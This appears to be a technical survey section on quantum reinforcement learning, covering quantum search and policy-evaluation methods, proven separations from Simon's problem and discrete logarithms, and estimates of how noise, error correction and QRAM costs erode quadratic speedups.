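Gradient methods improve a policy that already earns some reward. When rewards are rare, a learner first has to find one. To find one, Dunjko and colleagues (2016) use the quantum search over action sequences described earlier for deterministic environments. If episodes last M steps and only one sequence is rewarded, the search takes on the order of M√(A^M) steps.

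A rewarded sequence is not yet a policy. In a maze with signposts, a good learner should discover that it has to follow the signs, so that it also succeeds when the maze changes. The quantum learner therefore continues as follows:

1. It plays the sequence once in the ordinary way and records what it observes at each step.
2. It simulates a classical learner internally and restarts the simulation until that learner happens to go through exactly this successful episode.
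3. It lets the simulated learner, now with the experience of an early success, take over.

The second stage can take a very long time, but it uses no interactions with the environment. Dunjko and colleagues prove that the quantum learner outperforms the original classical learner if early success makes the classical learner better later. They call such combinations of learner and environment luck-favoring.

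They describe the improvement as quadratic in learning time and exponential in performance over a limited period. Both descriptions fit the 30-step lock. In the two million steps that the quantum search takes, a learner that plays at random completes about 66,000 episodes and has only a 1 in 16,000 chance of opening the lock. The gap in success rates at that point grows exponentially with the length of the lock, but it closes once the random learner has played for about the square of the quantum search time.

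The method extends to random environments if the learner can access the source of the randomness. It uses superposition to estimate each sequence's probability of reward, then amplifies the sequences whose probability is above a threshold p. This multiplies the number of steps by about 1/p.

### Searching for a policy or a worst case

In *Quantum Policy Iteration via Amplitude Estimation and Grover Search*, Wiedemann, Hein and colleagues (2022) search through policies instead of action sequences. They first build a superposition of the trajectories for a given policy and use amplitude estimation to estimate the policy's average total reward, with the usual quadratic speedup over averaging sampled rewards. They then place all deterministic policies in superposition, evaluate them together, and repeatedly search for one that is better than the best found so far.

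They conjecture, but do not prove, that the number of search rounds grows like the square root of the number of policies. With S states and A actions there are A^S policies. The machine has only 4 policies, but an environment with 100 states and 100 actions has 10²⁰⁰, so the search would take about 10¹⁰⁰ rounds. In the earlier example, classical value iteration with a simulator needs about 10¹² draws for an environment of this size. Value iteration works because the learner can improve the action in each state separately, and the search doesn't use this structure.

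As in the search over actions, the probability of a bad estimate must be well below 1/N, where N is now the number of policies. Wiedemann and colleagues' bound on the work needed to evaluate a policy is about 1/(εδ) for a failure probability δ, so making δ that small would add more work than the search saves. Taking the median of repeated estimates avoids this.

Their demonstration is a simulated two-armed bandit. They explain that existing quantum computers cannot run even the evaluation step, and that classical simulation quickly becomes impossible. A 10 × 10 maze with four actions has 400^H trajectories, or about 10²⁶ for ten steps, and the simulation has to store an amplitude for each.

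*Quantum Robust Inner Minimization for Reinforcement Learning*, an ICML 2026 paper, presents QRIM, a method that searches among environments. In robust reinforcement learning, the learner prepares for differences between training and deployment by optimising against the worst of N candidate environments. Checking every candidate takes N queries per round of training. QRIM finds the worst one with about √N queries, or on the order of 100 for 10,000 candidates, and leaves the rest of the training unchanged. The paper reports that the speedup in queries persisted despite hardware noise in tests in simulation and on a 127-qubit IBM processor.

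This is a more natural use of quantum search than the search over policies, because the candidates are models on the learner's own computer and may have no order to exploit. However, many robust methods consider all transition probabilities within a certain distance of an estimate. A classical learner can then often calculate the worst case by convex optimisation, without searching a list.

### A search on a photonic chip

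Earlier experiments put quantum hardware inside the learner but kept its communication with the environment classical. Bukov and Marquardt note that this can make the choice of actions quadratically faster but does not necessarily reduce the learning time. *Experimental quantum speed-up in reinforcement learning agents* (Saggio, Asenbeck and colleagues, 2021) made the communication itself quantum. The learner and environment occupied different areas of a 4.9 by 2.4 millimetre programmable optical chip, and a single photon travelled between them.

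The task corresponds to finding one rewarded action sequence among 100, so the initial chance of success is 1%. Each sequence starts with a weight of 1, and the learner chooses sequences in proportion to their weights. Each reward adds 2 to the weight of the sequence that earned it. After one reward, the probability of choosing that sequence is 3/102, and after 29 it exceeds 0.37, the level at which Saggio and colleagues considered the task learned.

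The quantum learner used the same update rule but alternated between two kinds of episode. In the first, it sent a superposition of sequences to the environment and performed one round of Grover's search, which raised the chance of picking the rewarded sequence from 1% to 8.8%. In the second, it was to play the chosen sequence classically and collect any reward. Two classical episodes would have given about a 2% chance of picking the rewarded sequence.

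The advantage disappears as the learner improves, because a single round of the search then overshoots. If q is the classical strategy's probability of success in one episode, the quantum strategy has an expected reward of q(3 − 4q)² over two episodes, compared with 2q for the classical strategy. The two are equal at q ≈ 0.396, where the learner switches to the classical strategy.

Saggio and colleagues averaged the results of 165 learners. The classical strategy took 270 episodes to reach 0.37, and the quantum strategy took 100, which is 63% fewer. The theoretical predictions were 293 and 97 episodes.

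The experiment demonstrates a constant-factor improvement, not a quadratic one, because one round of search can reduce the learning time by at most a factor of 4.5, however rare the reward. A quadratic speedup requires more successive rounds as the task grows. According to Saggio and colleagues, a device that can perform n rounds reduces the learning time by a factor of about 4n while rewards are rare.

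The chip also used one qubit to represent all 100 sequences, with one state for "rewarded" and one for "not rewarded", instead of searching through them separately. The builders therefore had to know the answer when they programmed it. They did not physically run the classical test episodes that follow the quantum ones, because the circuit was reliable enough to make the result predictable. They also assumed that the learner knew its current chance of success, which determines when to switch strategies.

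The classical learner in the comparison is weak for this task. It may try the same unrewarded sequence many times, and it needs 29 rewards before it counts as having learned. In a deterministic environment, a learner that tries the 100 sequences one after another finds the right one after about 50 episodes on average and can then repeat it. The experiment shows that quantum communication speeds up one particular learning rule, measured in episodes rather than seconds.

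### Hidden structure and an exponential gap

Grover's search requires no assumptions about where the reward is, and its speedup is at most quadratic. A larger speedup requires structure that only a quantum learner can exploit. *Exponential improvements for quantum-accessible reinforcement learning* takes such a structure from Simon's problem.

In Simon's problem, a function f maps n-bit strings to n-bit strings. A secret string z pairs up the inputs. Two different inputs have the same output if and only if they differ in exactly the positions where z has a 1. For n = 3 and z = 110, the pairs are 000 and 110, 001 and 111, 010 and 100, and 011 and 101. A classical learner has to find two inputs with the same output, which takes on the order of 2^(n/2) queries.

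A quantum learner queries f on a superposition of all inputs and measures the output, which leaves a superposition of one pair of inputs, for example √½|010⟩ + √½|100⟩. Measuring this directly would give only one of the two strings, so the learner first applies an operation that makes the pair's contributions cancel for half of all outcomes. The remaining outcomes are the strings that share an even number of 1s with z. For z = 110 these are 000, 001, 110 and 111. Each outcome gives an equation about z. The outcome 001 shows that the last bit of z is 0, and 110 shows that the first two bits are equal, so 110 is the only non-zero solution. In general, about n queries are enough.

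The paper turns this into an MDP. The learner enters a string one bit at a time, so an episode has n steps, and the last state shows the value of f. The learner receives a reward only if the string is z. An additional action moves the learner to a random point in the first half of the rewarded path, so the best policy has to respond to the current state rather than repeat a fixed sequence. This action also reveals up to half of z, which leaves about n/2 bits unknown.

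For this environment, the paper proves that any classical learner needs at least 2^(n/4) steps, divided by a polynomial in n, while a quantum learner needs on the order of n². For n = 400, 2^(n/4) is about 10³⁰ and n² is 160,000. The result is consistent with the lower bounds proportional to S, because those hold for learners that must succeed on every MDP, whereas this learner knows in advance how the environment hides a string.

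The separation needs no unproven assumption about computational difficulty, but it does require that the environment allow coherent access and that both learners treat f as a black box. Dunjko and colleagues acknowledge that such environments may seem artificial. They suggest games that a program plays against itself, where coherent access is possible because the program simulates the game. They also describe a construction with a game-like recursive structure, whose speedup is greater than any polynomial but less than exponential.

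In self-play, however, a classical learner could read the code for f instead of only running it. An exponential advantage would then require the additional computational assumption that no fast classical algorithm can find z from the code.

### A separation in computing time

*Parametrized quantum policies for reinforcement learning* (2021) obtains a separation between quantum and classical learners with entirely classical interaction. Its environments rely on the discrete logarithm, which is the exponent that gives a particular remainder when a power of a fixed number is divided by a prime. For example, with powers of 2 and the prime 11, the discrete logarithm of 5 is 4, because 2⁴ = 16 leaves the remainder 5. For primes with thousands of digits, nobody knows a fast classical method for finding the exponent, but Shor's quantum algorithm does it efficiently.

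The learner sees such a remainder as the state, and the right action depends on which half of the range the exponent lies in, where the starting point of the halves is unknown. Without the exponents, the right actions look random. A learner that can compute them can arrange the examples on a circle, where each action occupies one arc, and about a hundred examples then locate the boundaries to within roughly 1%.

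A classical learner with unlimited time could compute the exponents by trying all of them, and would then need just as few examples. The separation is therefore in computing time, not sample complexity, as it must be when the interaction is classical. The result also assumes that there is no fast classical algorithm for discrete logarithms, which is widely believed but unproven. The separation based on Simon's problem is proven, but for black-box queries.

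### Trained circuits without guarantees

Most work called quantum reinforcement learning has no proven speedup. Researchers replace the neural network in a standard algorithm with a parametrized quantum circuit and train it on classical data. Bossens and colleagues cite studies in which such circuits needed fewer weights than neural networks. But a model with fewer weights does not necessarily learn from fewer samples, and a circuit that interacts with its environment classically cannot need fewer samples than the best classical learner. It might still learn a particular task faster than a particular network, but only experiments can establish this.

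Such experiments are easy to misread because the results of reinforcement learning vary greatly between runs with different random starting points. *Benchmarking Quantum Reinforcement Learning* (Meyer, Ufrecht and colleagues, 2025) proposes a statistical procedure that estimates how many samples a method needs to reach a given performance and tests whether one method outperforms another. The study, which took about 40,000 processor-core hours, found possible advantages for quantum circuits in some settings but cast doubt on earlier claims of superiority.

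A classical model may be able to reproduce a quantum circuit that performs well. If a circuit encodes an input x by rotating qubits, its output is a sum of sines and cosines of x with a limited set of frequencies. For one qubit rotated once, the probability of measuring 1 is (1 − cos x)/2. The designer knows the frequencies in advance, so a classical program can fit the coefficients and then replace the circuit as a "classical surrogate". *Towards Surrogate Based Dequantization of Quantum Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies this approach for reinforcement learning.

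Whether a surrogate is practical depends on the number of inputs. If a circuit encodes each input five times, each input multiplies the number of coefficients by up to 11. With 4 inputs, as in the common test of balancing a pole on a cart, there are at most 11⁴ = 14,641 coefficients, which an ordinary computer handles easily. With 20 inputs there could be about 10²¹, and a surrogate would need further simplification. A surrogate is therefore most likely to work on small benchmarks. Surrogates do not affect the speedups for gradients and searches, which come from querying the environment in superposition, not from the form of the policy.

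## From fewer queries to less running time

Making fewer queries saves a quantum learner time only if each query does not take much longer than a classical sample. The query count excludes the running time of the simulator's reversible circuit, the overhead of error correction, and the work of looking up stored values in superposition. It also doesn't reflect that a classical learner can spread its samples over many processors, while quantum mean estimation must make its queries one after another. According to published estimates, these disadvantages far outweigh the savings from fewer queries in the example with S = A = 100, γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1.

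### How much slower a query may be

Ignoring logarithmic factors, the classical learner in this example needs 10¹² draws, and the first algorithm of Wang and colleagues needs 10⁸ queries. The quantum algorithm is therefore faster than a single classical processor only if a query takes less than 10,000 times as long as a draw.

Logarithmic factors shrink this margin. The classical bound of Sidford and colleagues, as Ambainis and colleagues state it, contains the factors ln(ΓSA/(δε)) and ln(Γ/ε). For δ = 0.01 these are 20.7 and 6.9, which gives 1.4 × 10¹⁴ draws if the unspecified constant is 1. The quantum bound is

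SA(Γ^1.5/ε + Γ²) · ln⁴(Γ/ε) · ln(SAΓ/δ),

or 8.4 × 10¹² queries. A query may now take only 17 times as long as a draw.

Much of the factor ln⁴(Γ/ε) is avoidable. One power comes from the number of epochs, two from Montanaro's mean estimation routine, and one from a simplification at the end of the proof. The same algorithm would need roughly 10¹¹ queries without the simplification and with Montanaro's routine replaced by Kothari and O'Donnell's, which Doriguello also uses. But the classical bound has improved too, and Zurek and Chen's has a single logarithmic factor, ln(SA/δ), which is 13.8 here.

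| Bounds compared | Classical draws | Quantum queries | How many times longer a query may take |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without logarithms | 10¹² | 10⁸ | 10,000 |
| Sidford and colleagues; Wang and colleagues | 1.4 × 10¹⁴ | 8.4 × 10¹² | 17 |
| Zurek and Chen; Wang and colleagues | 1.4 × 10¹³ | 8.4 × 10¹² | 1.6 |
| Zurek and Chen; Wang and colleagues with newer mean estimation | 1.4 × 10¹³ | about 10¹¹ | about 100 |

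All these counts are upper bounds, so their ratios compare guarantees rather than what the learners would need. Setting the constants to 1 also understates both the quantum and classical counts. The quantum algorithm estimates its main averages with a safety factor of 0.01, which alone multiplies that part of the count by 100, and the explicit classical guarantee for this example is 2 × 10¹⁶ draws.

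### Noise and long chains of queries

In the example, each of the main averages takes about 10,000 successive queries on the same quantum state. If each query fails with probability 1/1,000, the chance that all 10,000 succeed is about 0.005%. *Amplitude-amplified coherence detection and estimation* (2025) uses a similar rough calculation and points out that noise can quickly eliminate a quadratic speedup.

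An oracle that fails at a fixed rate removes the quantum speedup for search, and Regev and Schiff give an intuitive reason in *Impossibility of a Quantum Speed-up with a Faulty Oracle*. Each round of Grover's search consists of two reflections, one of which is the oracle call. If a call silently does nothing, the other reflection is applied twice in a row and cancels itself. The reflections then come in the opposite order, so the state rotates backwards until the next failure. The state therefore takes a random walk instead of steadily approaching the marked item, and a random walk needs about N steps to cover a distance that takes √N steps in a straight line.

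Their bound implies that any algorithm needs more than pN/(10(1−p)) calls when the oracle fails with probability p. For 100 million items and a failure rate of 1%, that is about 101,000 calls, compared with 7,854 rounds of Grover's search with a reliable oracle. *Noisy Quantum Query Complexity via Fractional Block Sensitivity* (2026) extends such lower bounds to dephasing, a kind of noise that destroys the relations between amplitudes. Its main theorem also covers noise that changes over time, such as dephasing that gets worse during a computation.

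Mean estimation loses its advantage more gradually. In one of the noise models that Chen and Cai use, the signal fades by a factor of e^(−d/2000) after d successive uses of the oracle, so only 0.7% of it is left after 10,000 uses. The learner does better to stop each chain of uses after about 2,000 and average the results of many chains. Reaching an error of ε then takes about 1/(2000ε²) uses, which is 2,000 times fewer than classical sampling needs but grows at the same rate as ε shrinks. An error of 1/10,000 takes 50,000 uses, compared with 10,000 without noise, and an error of one in a million takes 500 million, compared with a million.

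### A bandit algorithm for noisy hardware

Chen and Cai designed their bandit algorithm for such conditions. To estimate an arm's mean reward, it keeps a weighted collection of candidate values and repeats the following steps:

1. It chooses the number of amplification rounds that should reduce its remaining uncertainty the most, given the noise.
2. It runs the circuit several times with that number of rounds and counts the rewards.
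3. It raises the weights of the candidates that fit the count and lowers the others.

The weighted average is the estimate, and the spread of the candidates is the exploration bonus. A badly disturbed measurement therefore leaves a large bonus instead of a falsely precise estimate.

The tests simulated a bandit with three arms, the best of which had a mean reward of 0.5. Each run had 5,000 rounds, and the results are averages over 50 runs. Without noise, an earlier type of quantum algorithm had much lower regret than a classical one for gaps of 0.01 and 0.005. Chen and Cai then tested four kinds of noise separately: the fading signal described above, a 3% chance of misreading the result, and two kinds of disturbance after each block of the circuit, with strengths of 5% and 8%. The new algorithm had the lowest regret of three quantum algorithms in all four tests. It also had the lowest regret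 in a linear bandit with ten arms, but by a smaller margin, because the regression already averages out some of the noise.

These results do not show that a quantum advantage survives the noise, because the noisy tests include no classical learner. The regret figures are also hard to compare with earlier theorems, because the algorithm as written runs a complete estimation with many oracle calls in every round, but the regret includes the chosen arm's gap only once per round. Chen and Cai leave tighter guarantees and tests on real hardware to future work.

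### The price of error correction

The limits on faulty oracles apply to black-box oracles. Regev and Schiff note that if the oracle is a circuit, the learner can apply error correction to the whole computation, including the oracle, and keep the speedup. A simulator whose source code is available is such a circuit, so noise does not rule out a quantum advantage, but error correction adds running time.

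Error correction spreads the information of one reliable qubit over many unreliable ones and checks them continually for errors. In *Focus beyond quadratic speedups for error-corrected quantum advantage*, Babbush, McClean and colleagues (2020) estimate how much this slows a computation. They assume superconducting qubits that make about one error in 1,000 operations, and the surface code, which arranges the qubits in a flat grid. One round of checks takes about a microsecond. A Toffoli gate takes about 165 rounds, which they round to 170 microseconds. A 3 GHz classical processor completes a clock cycle in 0.33 nanoseconds, about 500,000 times faster than the Toffoli gate.

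A quantum subroutine with only 100 Toffoli gates thus takes 17 milliseconds, while its classical counterpart takes 33 nanoseconds. Babbush and colleagues think this comparison understates the quantum computer's disadvantage, because many operations that a processor completes in one cycle would take thousands of Toffoli gates. They estimate that trapped-ion gates would be about 100 times slower still.

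With these figures, the example without logarithms takes nine hours on one classical processor core and 20 days on the quantum computer. With the published logarithms, it takes 55 days on the classical core and about 4,500 years on the quantum computer. With the newest bounds, it takes five days on the classical core and more than 50 years on the quantum computer.

A more realistic simulator widens the gap. By the conversion rule described earlier, a program of a million NAND gates becomes a circuit with up to two million Toffoli gates, so one query takes 340 seconds. At that rate, 10⁸ queries would take over a thousand years, whereas 10¹² classical draws would take about ten years if the processor needs one cycle per NAND gate.

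### Parallel samples

Babbush and colleagues used the slowdown to calculate a break-even time. Suppose a classical algorithm makes M² calls that take t_C each, and a quantum one makes M calls that take t_Q each. The quantum algorithm is faster once M exceeds t_Q/t_C, which is about 520,000 for the subroutine with 100 gates. At that break-even point, the quantum algorithm runs for 2.4 hours.

That comparison uses one classical core. Most problems with a quadratic quantum speedup, including averaging, split easily into independent parts that can run in parallel. Using a thousand classical cores raises both the required M and the break-even time a thousandfold. The table gives the break-even times for this subroutine at different degrees of speedup.

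| Speedup | One core | 1,000-fold parallelism | Million-fold parallelism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic | 2.4 hours | 100 days | 280 years |
| Cubic | 12 seconds | 6.4 minutes | 3.4 hours |
| Quartic | 1.4 seconds | 14 seconds | 2.3 minutes |

An error-corrected quantum computer is expected to need thousands of classical cores just to process its error checks, so it is reasonable to let the classical learner use as many. But not every calculation can be split perfectly across cores. If 0.1% of a calculation has to run in sequence, no number of cores can speed up the whole calculation more than a thousandfold.

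The break-even time is longer in reinforcement learning because the learner needs many averages. In the first algorithm of Wang and colleagues, M is about Γ^1.5/ε for each state-action pair. For Γ = 100, M reaches 520,000 when ε falls to about 0.002. The example has 10,000 state-action pairs, so the break-even time is 10,000 times 2.4 hours, or 2.8 years. Against 1,000 cores, it is 2,800 years, and ε has to fall to two millionths. Both estimates ignore logarithmic factors.

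A quantum learner could also divide the pairs among several machines. With 10,000 error-corrected quantum computers, the log-free example at ε = 0.1 would take about three minutes, compared with about three seconds on 10,000 classical cores.

### Reading the value function in superposition

Each time the learner averages over next states, it has to look up the stored value of every next state in the superposition. Wang and colleagues state that their running time matches their query count, up to logarithmic factors, only if the learner has QRAM and the classical simulator runs in constant time. *Quantum Sparse Recovery and Quantum Orthogonal Matching Pursuit* (2025) calls it standard practice to assume that a QRAM lookup takes almost no time.

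In *QRAM*, Jaques and Rattew (2023) dispute this practice. A classical memory can send a request to a single cell, but a request in superposition may involve every cell, so the device has to act on all of them. They also prove by counting that ordinary quantum circuits cannot avoid this work. A table of N bits can have 2^N different contents, and each requires a different operation. There are not enough circuits with far fewer than N gates to perform all these operations, so some tables need on the order of N gates per lookup.

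A standard circuit reads one of N entries with 4N − 8 T gates, which take a lot of resources in error-corrected computing. For 100 states, that is 392 T gates, or 98 reversible AND gates. If each AND gate takes as long as a Toffoli gate, one lookup takes 17 milliseconds, as long as the whole 100-gate simulator. For a million states, one lookup takes almost three minutes. Another circuit reduces the number of T gates to about √N by using more qubits, but its total number of gates still grows in proportion to N. Since the number of queries is proportional to S, the number of gates across all queries can grow like S².

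A lookup can be fast if the memory has a separate piece of quantum hardware for every cell. Jaques and Rattew call such a memory active if something has to control or correct the cells during a lookup, and they object that the control hardware could do the computation itself. For 10,000 states, an error-corrected memory would need roughly 10,000 classical processors. If these processors drew samples instead, they would cancel the example's 10,000-fold advantage, which ignores logarithmic factors.

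A passive memory would complete the lookup without intervention or error correction, so its parts would need to be almost free of noise. Jaques and Rattew found a flaw in every proposal they examined and consider a large passive QRAM that uses few resources unlikely. They suggest that some algorithms could tolerate a noisy memory and mention that noise might help a reinforcement learner to explore, but the simulator algorithms don't need to explore, so they would not benefit.

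They estimate that for memories of up to about a million bits, the overhead of a lookup makes little difference compared with the uncertainty about future quantum hardware, so their objections matter less for small memories. A learner that can calculate values from a short formula, such as a weighted sum of a few features, does not need the table.

### Estimates since 2021

Other early estimates supported the conclusion about quadratic speedups. *Quantum algorithm for credit valuation adjustments* (2021) examined a financial calculation that also estimates an average. It found that a quantum computer would be faster only if the required accuracy was high enough, though its improved circuits made the estimate less pessimistic than Babbush and colleagues'.

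Later work has reduced the resources needed for error correction, mainly the number of qubits. Babbush and colleagues cite a 2019 estimate that breaking RSA encryption with 2,048-bit keys would take 20 million noisy qubits and eight hours. *The Pinnacle Architecture* (2026), cited in an updated version of *Mind the gaps* (2025), lowers the estimate to 100,000 qubits by using a different family of codes. Needing fewer qubits makes a machine easier to build but does not increase its gate speed, which mostly determines the break-even time for a quadratic speedup.

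The most encouraging recent estimates are for simulating quantum physics, where the speedup is much larger than quadratic. *The FLuid Allocation of Surface code Qubits (FLASQ) cost model* (2025) concludes that error-corrected quantum computers may overtake classical ones sooner than expected, although classical computers might still be able to simulate the paper's examples. *Quantum-classical crossover in fault-tolerant quantum dynamics simulation* (2026) estimates that a quantum computer becomes faster once the simulated system has more than a few tens of sites. None of these estimates covers a reinforcement learning algorithm.

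Hardware has also improved. In 2025, Google Quantum AI reported error correction below the surface code's threshold, where adding qubits lowers the error rate. But Chen and Cai still describe practical devices in 2026 as noisy and intermediate in scale, and Simon (2025), in *Quantum Advantage in Resource Estimation*, writes that the next generation of machines still lacks useful applications. Forecasts are also uncertain, and *Standard estimators cannot represent fault-tolerant workloads at measured error rates* (2026) criticises the tools researchers use to make them.

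### Where a quantum learner could be faster

The break-even time for a quadratic speedup falls with the square of the gate speed. Babbush and colleagues calculate that, against 1,000-fold classical parallelism, gates ten times faster would reduce the break-even time for the 100-gate subroutine from 100 days to one day, and gates a hundred times faster would reduce it to 15 minutes. In the log-free example, gates a hundred times faster would cut the quantum time to five hours, compared with nine hours on one classical core, though two cores would be enough to match the quantum time.

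A small environment with a strict accuracy requirement is the best case for the existing algorithms. With two states and two actions, they have only four averages to estimate, and the memory is negligible. The break-even time against one core is then about ten hours.

If each simulator call already takes millions of gates, the value lookup and the gates between calls add relatively little to the running time. The difference in gate speed remains, however, and a simulator that takes ten times as long on both machines also makes the break-even time ten times as long.

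This changes if the environment is a quantum system, such as a material or a quantum device that the learner has to control. A quantum computer might then run the simulator faster than any classical computer could, and the saving in queries would reduce the running time further.

Speedups larger than quadratic are also less sensitive to these overheads. Babbush and colleagues find that with a quartic speedup, a quantum computer becomes faster than a classical one on computations that take only minutes, even if the classical computer has million-fold parallelism. *Quantum Advantage with Faulty Oracle* shows that speedups somewhat better than cubic persist even when the oracle's failures are not corrected. In reinforcement learning, the known speedups of this size are for specially constructed environments, such as the one based on Simon's problem.
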